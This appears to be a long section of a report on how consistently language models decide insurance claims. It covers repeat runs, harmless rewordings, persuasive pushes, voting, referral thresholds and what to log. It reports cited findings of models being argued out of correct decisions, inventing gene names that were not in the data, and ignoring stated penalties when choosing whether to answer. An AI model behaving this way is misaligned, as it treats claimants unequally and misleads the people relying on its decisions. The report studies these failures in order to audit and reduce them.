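Even the attempts that are in the log are hard to interpret. Suppose 200 claimants objected to a refusal in the chat and 60 of them got an approval. The 30% success rate combines the effect of objecting with the effect of any new facts the claimants supplied and with changes that would have happened if the model had decided again without an objection. The 200 also chose to object, perhaps because their refusals were poorly explained or were close calls. If a claimant gave up after two messages, the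 record makes the refusal look resistant to objections, although a third message might have worked.

In a deliberate test, claimants don't choose whether to object, what to say or when to stop. The insurer randomly selects some claims, approvals as well as refusals, and asks the model to decide them again after a fixed push. The model also decides the other claims again, but without a push. The difference between the two groups measures the effect of the push. The insurer can run the test on copies of old claims without affecting anybody. The log is still useful for choosing the push, because it shows which arguments claimants and staff use.

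### When an estimate expires

An estimate of disagreement applies to one model, one prompt and one mix of claims. The provider may change the model without notice, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* lists these silent updates among the causes of inconsistent results. The risk is greatest when a system requests "the latest version" by name. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested the model this way and did not log which version answered. In a separate test on the same day, logs showed that all 2,250 requests went to the same version, so the main runs probably used it too.

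After an update, the insurer can run a fixed set of saved claims through the new version and compare the flip rate with the old version's noise floor. It should measure that floor before the provider withdraws the old version.

Retraining can also change decisions for no good reason. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) measures how arbitrary a decision about a person is by how much different trained versions of a classifier disagree on it, and calls agreement between the versions self-consistency. A log from one trained version can't contain this variation, even if the insurer reruns every claim.

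The overall disagreement rate can change with the mix of claims, even if the model stays the same. Suppose two runs disagree on 2% of windscreen claims and 20% of water claims. If a tenth of all claims concern water, the overall rate is 3.8%. If a flood raises that share to half, the overall rate rises to 11%, although decisions on each type of claim are as stable as before. An insurer that keeps separate estimates for each type of claim can update the overall rate by reweighting them.

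### Moving a model to a new context

An insurer may test a model as a claims assistant and later use it to draft customer replies that contain the same decision. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) measured how far results transfer from one context to another. They asked models to choose between two countries on six questions, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. The models chose either in answer to a bare question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The 15 countries formed 105 pairs, and the models judged each pair 20 times for each question in each context.

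For Llama-3.3-70B, they also reworded the instructions in every context and reran everything. They compared each pair of reworded contexts on each question, and the choices differed significantly in 31 of 60 comparisons. When they kept the context the same and compared the original wording with the new one, the choices differed significantly in only 3 of 30. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about three significant results in 60 comparisons and one or two in 30, so the effect of wording is hard to distinguish from no effect.

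With the original wording, there were fewer differences between contexts, at 22 of 60. The other four models had between 15 and 33, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most. Context therefore mattered in every model, but the comparison with wording used only one model and one alternative set of instructions.

These counts show how many comparisons had a statistically significant difference, not how often decisions flipped. With thousands of decisions in each comparison, even a small difference can be significant. The test also left out decisions that changed when the two countries swapped places, about a fifth of the total, so it excluded many of the marginal ones. A second analysis, based on each country's rank, is consistent with the first. Ranks differed significantly in 36% of comparisons between contexts and 9% of comparisons between wordings.

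Some of the change may be appropriate. A vlog script is written in the voice of the person who will read it aloud, and a model might reasonably choose the country that suits the audience. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its guess about what the user wants. An insurance policy should mean the same thing in a letter and on a form, so changes between formats are harder to justify for claims.

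The study may overstate the problem for claims that follow explicit rules, because the models differed less often on questions with a factual basis. Across all five models, 31% of comparisons on those questions differed, compared with 40% on matters of taste. But the study didn't test decisions on insurance claims, and 31% is still too high for an insurer to assume that its results will transfer.

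Trhlik and colleagues also argue that a bare question is itself a context, not a neutral baseline. In their data, all five models favoured richer countries more under the bare question than on average across the contexts. An auditor who pastes claims into an empty chat window is therefore testing the model in a setting that no claimant will encounter. Reruns should include the full production prompt, and a new use of the model needs its own sample.

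### What to log

A few fields, recorded for every run, make most of these estimates possible:

| Field | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Claim number, attempt number and time | Linking retries and reruns to the original, with no decision overwritten |
| Purpose of the run: live, random rerun or test | Keeping test results out of the live approval rate |
| How the claim entered the sample, and with what probability | Correcting for groups that the insurer reran more often |
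| The complete input, including instructions, option order and retrieved documents | Replaying the same case later |
| The exact model version that answered, and the settings | Knowing when an estimate has expired |
| Whether the answer came from a cache | Excluding false agreement |
| The full output, the decision and the probability of each option, if available | Checking for parsing errors and finding close cases |
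| The task or channel in which the model decided | Separating contexts |
| What changed since the last attempt: nothing, new facts or only an argument | Separating noise, evidence and pressure |
| The final outcome, and whether a person changed it | Finding decisions that were stable but wrong |

The provider may not reveal every setting or any probabilities, in which case the log should say so and not leave the field blank.

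The complete input is the hardest field to keep, because it contains personal data and may run to many pages. An insurer that can't keep it for every claim can keep it for a random sample, chosen as claims arrive. A digital fingerprint of the input is enough to prove that two runs received the same text, but the insurer can't use it to rerun a claim.

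## Sorting the cases, and what each kind puts at risk

An insurer can sort its claims into the three kinds using the results of repeated runs, harmless changes and deliberate pressure. It first has to decide how much change to tolerate and how much pressure to apply, because both choices affect the label a claim gets.

### A sorting procedure

The insurer carries out three tests in order. It runs the original claim 50 times, each altered version 50 times, and the claim 50 times with each push, and counts the runs that depart from the claim's usual decision.

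| Test | Few runs change | In between | Many runs change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the claim | 0–1: go to the next test | 2–9: undetermined | 10 or more: marginal (borderline) |
| Make each harmless change | 0–1: go to the next test | 2–9: undetermined | 10 or more: marginal (easily flipped) |
| Apply each push | 0–18 under every push: stable | 19–31: undetermined | 32 or more under any push: effort-intensive |

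The first two tests allow the decision to change in up to 10% of runs. If the true rate is 10%, 50 runs produce ten or more changes only about 2.5% of the time, and one or none only 3.4% of the time. The insurer can therefore be reasonably confident that the rate is above 10% after ten or more changes, and below it after one or none. Two to nine changes could come from a rate on either side, so the insurer needs more runs. The third test checks whether a push reverses most runs, and its limits are calculated the same way around 50%. An insurer that tries many altered versions should repeat any test that a claim fails, because each extra version adds another chance of a false alarm.

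If the model returns probabilities, the insurer can skip many of these runs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev's verdicts changed between repeated runs only when their average probability was close to 0.5, so an insurer with a similar model could start by rerunning the claims with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. The insurer would still have to test the other claims with harmless changes, since reversing the options can flip even high-probability decisions.

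Claim B is marginal because it produces 23 refusals in the first test. Claims A and C produce no refusals in the first two tests. Four rounds of argument then change 41 of claim C's 50 runs to refusals, so claim C is effort-intensive. Claim A is stable because none of the attempts to change the decision succeed.

Claim C's label depends on how much pressure the insurer tries and what limit it applies to the results. The most effective single message, a 100-word argument about an exclusion, produced 9 refusals, so claim C would have counted as stable if the insurer had tried only single messages. If the insurer had also applied the 10% limit to pressure, the same 9 refusals would have left the claim undetermined. A stricter limit can also affect claim A. A decision that changes 5% of the time still produces 50 matching runs about 8% of the time, so an insurer with a 5% limit needs 59 matching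 runs before a claim passes the first test.

Thresholds make a similar difference in published results. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which an AI agent is about to do something for a user, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Each model judged every scenario five times, choosing whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, gave the same answer all five times on 66.0% of the scenarios, and at least four times on 81.4%. If a stable decision requires five matching answers, about a third of the model's decisions are marginal. If four are enough, fewer than a fifth are. The threshold matters less for Claude Opus 4.8, whose corresponding figures are 93.6% and 98.1%.

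Some cases remain undetermined even after more runs. Qwen 3.6 27B gave an unusable answer in 53 of its 780 runs in the same study, and the software can't count a decision from an output it can't parse. Readers may also disagree about whether an altered version kept all the facts. The insurer should report these claims separately, because adding them to the stable group would make the system look better than the evidence supports.

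The tests also have to use the task that the deployed system performs. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools. Every model paused to consult the user less often than it had when only judging a proposed action, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, an insurer whose model issues payments itself should not sort claims by asking the model whether it would approve them.

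### A day of 1,000 claims

Suppose the insurer sorts one day's 1,000 claims and finds 850 stable, 100 effort-intensive and 50 marginal. Suppose also that 2% of the stable decisions are wrong and that the marginal claims are evenly split. If the insurer then reruns everything once, it will see roughly this:

| Kind | Claims | Changes on a second run | What the second run misses |
|---|---|---|---|
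| Stable | 850 | None | 17 wrong decisions |
| Effort-intensive | 100 | None | Which decisions would give way, and to whom |
| Marginal | 50 | About 25 | Which of the two decisions is right |

The second run changes 2.5% of decisions, all of them marginal, and reveals none of the 17 stable errors. If each of the 50 marginal claims has one right answer, a model that splits evenly on them gets about 25 wrong, which is more than the 17 errors among all 850 stable claims. But the insurer can find many of these marginal errors by checking the claims whose decisions changed.

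An approval rate would hide all of this. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) similarly warns that an online platform may not notice it is removing too much or too little if it can't tell correct decisions from wrong or arbitrary ones.

Someone has to compare decisions with the policy to find the 17 errors. A random check of 100 stable claims would reveal two errors on average, and none about 12% of the time.

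### Stable decisions that are wrong

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, tested three models on a task for which the statistical program DESeq2 had already produced a reference answer. DESeq2 had compared gene activity under two conditions and given each gene a significance score. The models received its table of results and had to select genes by stated rules, ten times for each prompt. Riasat measured the overlap between two lists as the number of genes on both divided by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1.

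| Overlap | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the program's list, clearly significant genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| With the program's list, less significant genes | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| With the program's list, top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Between repeated runs, top 20 borderline genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the borderline genes, all three models gave the same answer every time, but only Gemini's answer matched the program's. GPT-5.2 scored 0.14, which for two lists of 20 genes means that about 5 genes were on both.

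Claude's zeros may have occurred because it was not working from the table at all. It failed even the simple filter that the other two models got exactly right, and in another task it named 20 genes per run that were not in the table. Repeated runs would not have revealed the problem, because the invented names kept recurring. The study used a single dataset, so it shows that perfect repetition and serious error can occur together, but not how often they do.

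Consistency is a poor basis for choosing a model, even though more consistent models may be more accurate on average. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), models extracted the structure of prompts whose parts were already labelled. Consistency correlated with accuracy at 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the measure of accuracy, but none of these correlations held when one outlying model was excluded. Mistral-large-3, with 675 billion parameters, was more consistent than ministral-3, with 8 billion, but less accurate.

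A rule can also be consistent because it ignores most of the facts. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that searches each scenario for risky words and for phrases about missing information. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 69.1% of the scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But when two scenarios differed in one important respect, such as whether the user could undo a deletion, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs. The models responded as expected in 46–71% of the pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, which inflates its agreement score. A claims system could have the same weakness. A model that approved every claim with a receipt attached would look stable even if some of the receipts belonged to other people.

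A model can also answer consistently when people disagree about the question. The annotators in Pochampally's study were unanimous on 79 scenarios and split two to one on 70. On average, the models gave the same answer all five times on 80.7% of the split scenarios and 78.2% of the unanimous ones. If an insurer looked for disputed claims only where the model's decisions varied, it could miss most of them.

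In some scenarios, a user asked the agent only to check a calendar for conflicts, but the agent was about to move a meeting. When the instruction no longer asked for the proposed action, the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the annotators' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. The models' decisions were nearly uniform on a question that split the annotators almost evenly. However, the annotators were only three computer-science students, and other people might have agreed more.

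*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked leading models 500 questions from court cases in which the judges had disagreed, repeating each question 20 times. The models sometimes favoured different parties when asked the same question again. All of the questions were disputed, so the result can't show whether models are steadier on questions that judges agree about.

Stable errors affect everyone in the same position. Suppose all 17 errors occur because the model misreads the policy and treats burst pipes as gradual damage. Every claimant with a burst pipe is refused, and resubmitting the claim doesn't help. After a hard frost, the same mistake could produce hundreds of refusals in a day. But it is easy to correct once someone finds it, because the insurer can search its records for burst pipes and reopen those claims.

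### Marginal decisions and repeated attempts

Marginal decisions can give people with the same case different outcomes. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured how often this happened, using 1,000 complaints from the US consumer finance regulator's public database. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles were meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education levels and social positions. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then decided whether the complainant should receive money, another remedy or nothing.

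GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.6–3.3% for Jev. Depending on the system, the decision about money varied across the 36 styles for 10% to 23% of complaints.

Style did not cause all of these differences. When Priest ran identical texts through GPT-4o-mini again on a later day, 2.8% received a different remedy. Some rewrites also changed the facts. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites, and one flagged important changes in 3.3% and the other in 11.7%. But 94% of GPT-4o-mini's disagreement remained after excluding the flagged rewrites, so factual changes probably explain little of it.

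Group averages barely showed the disagreement between versions. Complaints in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status writers received slightly more generous remedies, but no difference in the rate of payment exceeded 0.5 percentage points. Rewriting every complaint in one standard style cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% without clearly reducing the disagreement. An auditor therefore has to measure bias and inconsistency separately. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) makes the same distinction for criminal sentencing, arguing that different sentences for similar offenders are unfair even when they don't consistently disadvantage any group.

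Marginal decisions also reward people who try again. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of approval, the chance of at least one approval in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Chance on each attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 25% | 58% | 76% | 94% |
| 54% (claim B) | 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Retrying helps fraudulent claims as much as valid ones, so a model that refuses a fraudulent claim 90% of the time will probably approve it within ten independent attempts. Attempts are not independent when the model repeats the same calculation, as it often does at temperature zero. But if the decision is easily flipped, rewording the claim each time may still make the attempts close to independent.

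About 25 of the 50 marginal claims in the invented day are refused at first. If 10 of those claimants resubmit up to five times, with an even chance on each attempt, nearly all of them will succeed. The other 15 accept the first answer and get nothing, although their claims are just as good.

### Who benefits from pressing

Effort-intensive decisions favour people with the skill, time or position to push for a different answer. Suppose all 100 effort-intensive decisions in the invented day are refusals that a well-argued reply would reverse, and 20 claimants write one. Those 20 get paid and the other 80 don't, even if all 100 claims are equally strong.

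Hedden and Raghavan (2026) observe in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people who can submit more job applications tend to be wealthier, and that better-off people can usually put more time and money into improving their chances. But they also note that unemployed people may have more time and a stronger motive, so the better-off may not always gain most.

Language models may narrow the gap in writing skill. Nikeghbal and colleagues used model-written arguments to overturn correct answers. A claimant with a chatbot could therefore probably produce similar arguments, but she would still have to know that arguing might work.

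Priest's results suggest that polished writing alone has little effect. Priest also edited the facts in some complaints, either adding a documented bank error with a financial loss or making the problem the writer's own fault. The difference between these two versions was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest difference between writing styles, depending on the system. A claimant who knows which facts matter therefore has a much greater advantage than one who only writes well. The insurer could reduce that advantage by asking every claimant for those facts on the form.

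With an approval like claim C, the risk is pressure from the insurer's own staff. If a manager gets the decision reversed, the claimant may never learn that the model first decided in her favour.

### Is inconsistency itself a wrong?

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes two meanings of "arbitrary". A decision-maker is arbitrary if it applies a rule inconsistently, or if it consistently applies a rule that has no good reason behind it, like a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Marginal decisions are arbitrary in the first sense, and stable errors can be in the second.

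The chapter gives two reasons why inconsistency wrongs people. Two people who are alike in every relevant way may get different outcomes only because they applied at different times, and people can't plan their lives around decisions they can't predict. The chapter adds that careless reasons for a serious decision show a lack of respect for the person affected, even if that person could try elsewhere.

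Another view is that one arbitrary decision wrongs nobody by itself. A lender with a poor screening rule mainly reduces its own profits, and an applicant has no right to demand that the lender pursue those profits efficiently. She can apply to another lender, unless they all use the same rule. Being rejected by every lender is a large enough loss of opportunity to need a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Hedden and Raghavan attribute the best-known form of this worry to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors. Jain, Suriyakumar, Creel and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, locate the problem in bottlenecks, where a set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunities.

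The second view has an exception for decision-makers who have promised to use certain criteria, and an insurance policy is such a promise. If claim B meets the policy's terms, the 23 refusals break the contract, and if it doesn't, the 27 approvals are mistakes. So even someone who sees nothing wrong with inconsistency in itself has reason to object to how claim B was treated.

There is some evidence that the same people fail everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined applications screened by models from the company pymetrics. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. Shared models can explain only a little of this, because although 142 pairs of employers shared at least one model, very few applicants were screened by the same model at two employers. Some people would also fail everywhere for good reason. *Picking on the Same Person*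 (2022), which gave the first mathematical definition of such repeated failure, cites the example of would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam.

Using different models may not prevent the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links biases that models share to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

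Hedden and Raghavan think critics have overstated the harm of using one algorithm everywhere. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or many. A candidate whom the first firm ranks second may get the next firm's job, since the top candidate is no longer available. Using different algorithms could change who the ten are, but not how many people go without a job. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because each outcome follows from one ranking.

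The argument about numbers depends on a fixed supply of jobs, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. If firms hired everyone above a fixed score, candidates would have a better chance with several different algorithms than with one. Insurance claims are closer to the fixed-score case, because an insurer should pay every valid claim regardless of how many others it pays. One consistent mistake can therefore increase the number of people who wrongly get nothing. A claimant also can't take her claim for a burst pipe to another insurer, so she faces a single decision-maker even if every insurer uses a different model. The point about finding errors still applies, as the search for burst pipes showed.

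Some philosophers defend randomness in its own right. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on John Broome's view that when several people have a claim to something scarce, a lottery respects the claims of those who lose by giving each person a chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job candidates have unequal claims, and fairness may require choosing the strongest candidate. They add that even if the fair chances were 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger candidate for certain would be closer to those chances than a coin toss.

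This defence of lotteries barely applies to claim B, because the insurer is not rationing a fixed number of approvals and a 54% chance of approval does not measure how much the claimant deserves. Deliberate variation may make more sense in hiring. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes it as desirable where uniform outcomes are a greater concern than arbitrary individual decisions, but also cites evidence that people strongly dislike randomness in automated decisions.

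According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, the law often requires governments to have a rational basis for their decisions, partly because people can't take their case to another government. Private companies have no such general duty. Insurers are private companies, but their claimants can't take a claim to another insurer either, and they may have rights under their contracts and insurance law that job applicants lack.

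Tests for discrimination can miss inconsistency. As a first check, US regulators use the four-fifths rule, which flags groups whose success rate is below 80% of another group's. Under the rule, smaller gaps can also be unlawful. The ratio at the widest gap Priest found was about 92%, so the check would not have flagged the system, even though it sometimes gave two versions of the same complaint different outcomes. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), which examines hiring under Canadian anti-discrimination law, notes that legal scholars have written little about a related form of arbitrariness, in which equally good models reach different decisions about the same person.

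## Deciding what to automate, repeat or refer to a person

Once the insurer has sorted its claims, it can let the model decide them, run the model several times and use the most common answer, send them to a person, rewrite the rule, or not use the system for that type of claim. The right choice also depends on how serious a wrong decision would be and whether anyone could undo it.

### Matching the response to the decision

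| Kind of decision | Usual response | When to do something else |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Automate, and check a random sample against the policy | Withhold the system if errors are serious and permanent |
| Marginal (borderline) | Refer to a person | Vote if errors are cheap and a test shows that voting helps |
| Marginal (easily flipped) | Rewrite the form or the rule | Refer until the new version passes the tests |
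| Effort-intensive | Automate, but send objections to a person | Refer if staff with a stake in the outcome can press the model |
| Undetermined | Refer while collecting more runs | Automate if either outcome would do little harm |

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) distinguishes three mistakes in an automated workflow: a wrong yes, a wrong no, and a failure to defer, which hides the model's uncertainty from everyone downstream. These mistakes differ in how easily people can correct them. An insurer can still pay a wrongly refused claim if the claimant appeals, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster. If only one of the possible decisions is reversible, the insurer can make that decision provisionally until a person reviews the claim.

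The model changed its decision on claim C only after four rounds of argument. The insurer can automate such claims fairly safely if the model decides each one from the file, in a new session where nobody can argue with it. New documents would then trigger a new decision, and objections would go to a person.

Rewriting is often the cheapest remedy, since one change can fix many claims. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) swapped the labels "yes" and "no" on workflow questions but left the description of each option in place. Jev changed 50.5% of its answers, compared with 1.3% on identical repeats. With digits or random letters as labels, it changed at most 2.8%. An insurer with this problem should change its labels before it hires reviewers. Rewriting the policy rule needs more care, because a clearer rule can lead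 a model to give the same wrong answer every time, as in Rhodes's study.

Withholding the system makes sense when errors are serious and permanent, or when so many decisions are unstable that using the system would save nothing after they were all referred to a person. It also makes sense when nobody can say what the right decisions are, because the insurer could not then measure the error rate.

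### What a vote changes

Suppose the model chooses one option in a share $p$ of runs. If $n$ runs are independent and $n$ is odd, that option wins a majority vote with probability

$$\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$$

| Share of single runs | Vote of 3 | Vote of 11 | Vote of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (claim B) | 56% | 61% | 72% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

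If a model chooses an option in 60% of single runs, a majority vote of eleven runs chooses it 75% of the time. Voting makes the outcome more repeatable, though perhaps less than an operator would hope. Two single runs agree 52% of the time, and two separate votes of eleven agree 63% of the time. The insurer most needs this improvement on claims like B, although voting helps least with these claims.

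The vote makes a correct decision more likely only when the model already favors the right option. If the option it chooses 60% of the time is right, the vote raises the chance of a correct decision from 60% to 75%. If that option is wrong, the chance falls from 40% to 25%. An insurer with equal numbers of both kinds of claim would get half of them right on average with or without the vote, but voting would mean running the model eleven times per claim instead of once.

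Whether voting improves accuracy therefore depends on how often the model favours the right answer on claims where its answers vary between runs. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how to check this for yes-or-no decisions by running the model twice, independently, on each of a set of cases with known answers. A majority vote of three runs is certain to beat a single run if pairs of runs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none.

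Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 such claims twice, and the model is right both times on 920, once on 60 and never on 20. A single run is right 95% of the time. Since 60 is more than twice 20, a majority vote over three runs will be more accurate, and Liu's formulas give it an accuracy of between 95.6% and 97.8%, ignoring sampling error. If the model had been wrong both times on 40 claims instead of 20, voting might have helped or hurt.

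Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that voting could help or harm when models checked whether coding agents had met stated requirements. With nine votes instead of one, five of six models gained 0.6 to 4.0 points. The sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. It was usually wrong on about a fifth of the requirements, and its accuracy on these fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three and zero with nine. The nine-vote accuracy had to be zero because Peng and colleagues selected the requirements that most of the same nine runs got wrong. The overall loss is therefore better evidence that voting can do harm.

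### Errors that every run shares

A majority vote across runs removes only errors that vary between them. If the model misreads "gradual damage" as covering burst pipes, it will do so in nearly every run, and the majority will be wrong too.

In one test on legal documents in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the same answer on all twelve repeats of every case, so a majority vote across the repeats could not have changed any answer. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), in which models voted on behalf of people, found that Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters. Using five runs instead of one did not improve representation of the worst-served groups. Even when individual runs vary, a wrong answer can repeatedly win the majority vote. When Qwen3.5-9B planned sequences of tool calls in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection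 Failures* (2026), 24 of the 25 wrong answers that had won a majority vote won again in an independent set of runs.

Polling different models has limited value because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors on graded scales, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A second model is therefore a weak check on the first model's confident decisions.

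Among the combinations in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), panels that mixed leading commercial models with open ones had the most independent errors and the most accurate majorities. The paper recommends using a small set of trusted labels to decide how to combine the votes. An insurer can also use disagreement without counting votes, by running a claim once with each order of the options and sending it to a person if the decisions differ.

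### Referral by threshold

When a model returns a probability with its decision, software can accept the decision if the probability reaches a threshold and otherwise refer it to a person. Rafe and Das call this a decision gate. The gate's coverage is the share of decisions it accepts, and its risk is the error rate among them. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk.

To choose a threshold for a target risk of 5%, the insurer needs claims with known right answers. It can pick the lowest threshold that keeps errors at 5% on one set of these claims, then measure the risk on a held-out set, because measuring it on the same claims would make the result look too good. The true risk can still exceed 5%, since a threshold that barely met the target on a few hundred claims may have done so by luck.

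A method called Learn-then-Test allows for that luck. In the version Rafe and Das used, the operator fixes 50 candidate thresholds before seeing any data. For each one, a statistical test calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true risk were above 5%. The operator makes the test stricter to account for trying 50 thresholds, then uses the lowest one that passes. The risk on new decisions is then at most 5%, with at least 90% probability.

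Rafe and Das compared the two methods on sorting virtual assistant requests into 150 categories and on workflow decisions such as whether to pay an invoice. The table shows Jev's results.

| | Held-out threshold | Guaranteed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant requests: coverage | 0.93 | 0.528 |
| Assistant requests: risk | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| Workflow decisions: coverage | 0.17 | 0.083 |

The guarantee cut coverage of the assistant requests from 93% to 53%, so an operator would have to refer nearly half of them instead of one in fourteen. The held-out threshold did meet the 5% target on these requests, but the upper confidence limit for its risk was 6.6%. On the workflow decisions it missed the target, with a risk of 5.8%. (The reference answers for the workflow decisions came from another model, so an "error" there is a disagreement with that model.)

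Much of the lost coverage comes from having little data. With 50 candidate thresholds and 90% confidence, each test can allow only a 0.2% chance of a false pass. A threshold with no errors must accept at least 122 labelled decisions to pass, because $0.95^{122}$ is just under 0.002. A threshold that accepts 1,000 decisions can pass with about 30 errors, or 3%. More labelled claims would let the insurer set a less cautious threshold with the same guarantee.

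The method also needs probabilities that distinguish good decisions from bad ones. When Rafe and Das read Gemma-4-31B's probabilities directly from its scores, nearly every request had a probability close to 1. The model's accuracy was 94%, but the method could not provide a guarantee at any threshold.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the labels to be correct and new decisions to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that if someone shuffled the two sets together, nothing about a decision would show which set it came from. Exchangeability fails if a flood changes the mix of claims, the provider updates the model, or the labelled claims came only from appeals.

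Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over accepted decisions. If burst-pipe claims make up a tenth of those decisions, the model could get 40% of them wrong and, with no other errors, still have an overall risk of 4%. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the model would keep a decision if someone argued against it.

Requests of a kind missing from the labelled set are particularly risky. At the held-out threshold, Jev accepted 31% of requests that fitted none of the 150 kinds. Adding an "out of scope" option reduced this to 19.5%. An insurer should likewise give the model a way to report that a document isn't a claim, and test whether the model uses it.

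### Telling the model about the stakes

An operator might prefer to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and let the model decide when to defer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 8 and deferring scores 0, the model should answer only when it estimates a greater than 8/9 (about 89%) chance of being right.

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave scoring rules to models from 2024. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, the best policy was to refuse every question, but three models refused only 6–42% of a set of hard science questions. When offered a pure gamble with the same scoring, they refused 93–99% of the time. The researchers inspected 100 answers and found that the models had worked out the expected score in only 4. The models could apparently do the calculation but rarely used it while also answering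 a question.

Models did better with separate calls for the answer, the confidence estimate and the decision to defer. On the science questions with the 8-point penalty, the average score of six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31, still below the zero they would have scored by refusing every question.

Later work suggests that other models have the same problem. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost every question even as the penalty for wrong answers rose. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls leading models "penalty-blind", but also reports that training with such a penalty produced models that deferred according to the risk. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model that had to adapt to several.

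*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows why a high rate of deferral can mislead an operator. Across twelve versions of small open models, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90% then lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it, so the models were responding to the format instruction and not to the threshold. Moon also cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

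Operators should apply the threshold in ordinary software, where it has the same effect every time, and use the prompt only to explain what deferring means.

### One referral decision

Suppose a wrong decision on a claim costs $1,000, counting the harm to the claimant as well as the insurer's own loss, and a review costs $40. Let $e$ be the chance that the model is wrong, $h$ the chance that the reviewer is wrong, $L$ the cost of an error and $R$ the cost of a review. Referral is cheaper when

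$$eL > R + hL, \quad\text{or}\quad e > \frac{R}{L} + h$$

If reviewers get 5% of claims wrong, automating and referring a claim cost the same when the model's chance of error is 0.04 + 0.05, or 9%. A windscreen claim on which the model has a 3% chance of error has an expected cost of $30 if automated and $90 if referred, so the insurer should automate it. A single run of the model on claim B is wrong about half the time, whichever decision is right. Automating that claim has an expected cost of around $500, so the insurer should refer it.

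The break-even point falls as errors become more expensive. It rises to 25% if an error costs only $200 and falls to 5.4% if an error costs $10,000. At $10,000, the price of a review hardly matters, and nearly all of the break-even point comes from the reviewer's own errors.

The insurer can estimate $e$ from the model's probabilities, if they match the error rates in a labelled sample, or from the error rate for that type of claim. It should estimate the reviewer's error rate from the referred claims, which are probably harder than average. If reviewers got 30% of claims like B wrong, a referral would cost $340, still less than $500. *UtilityBench* (2026) cites research on "learning to defer" that accounts for the expert's performance in the same way.

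### What reviewers add, and what they get wrong

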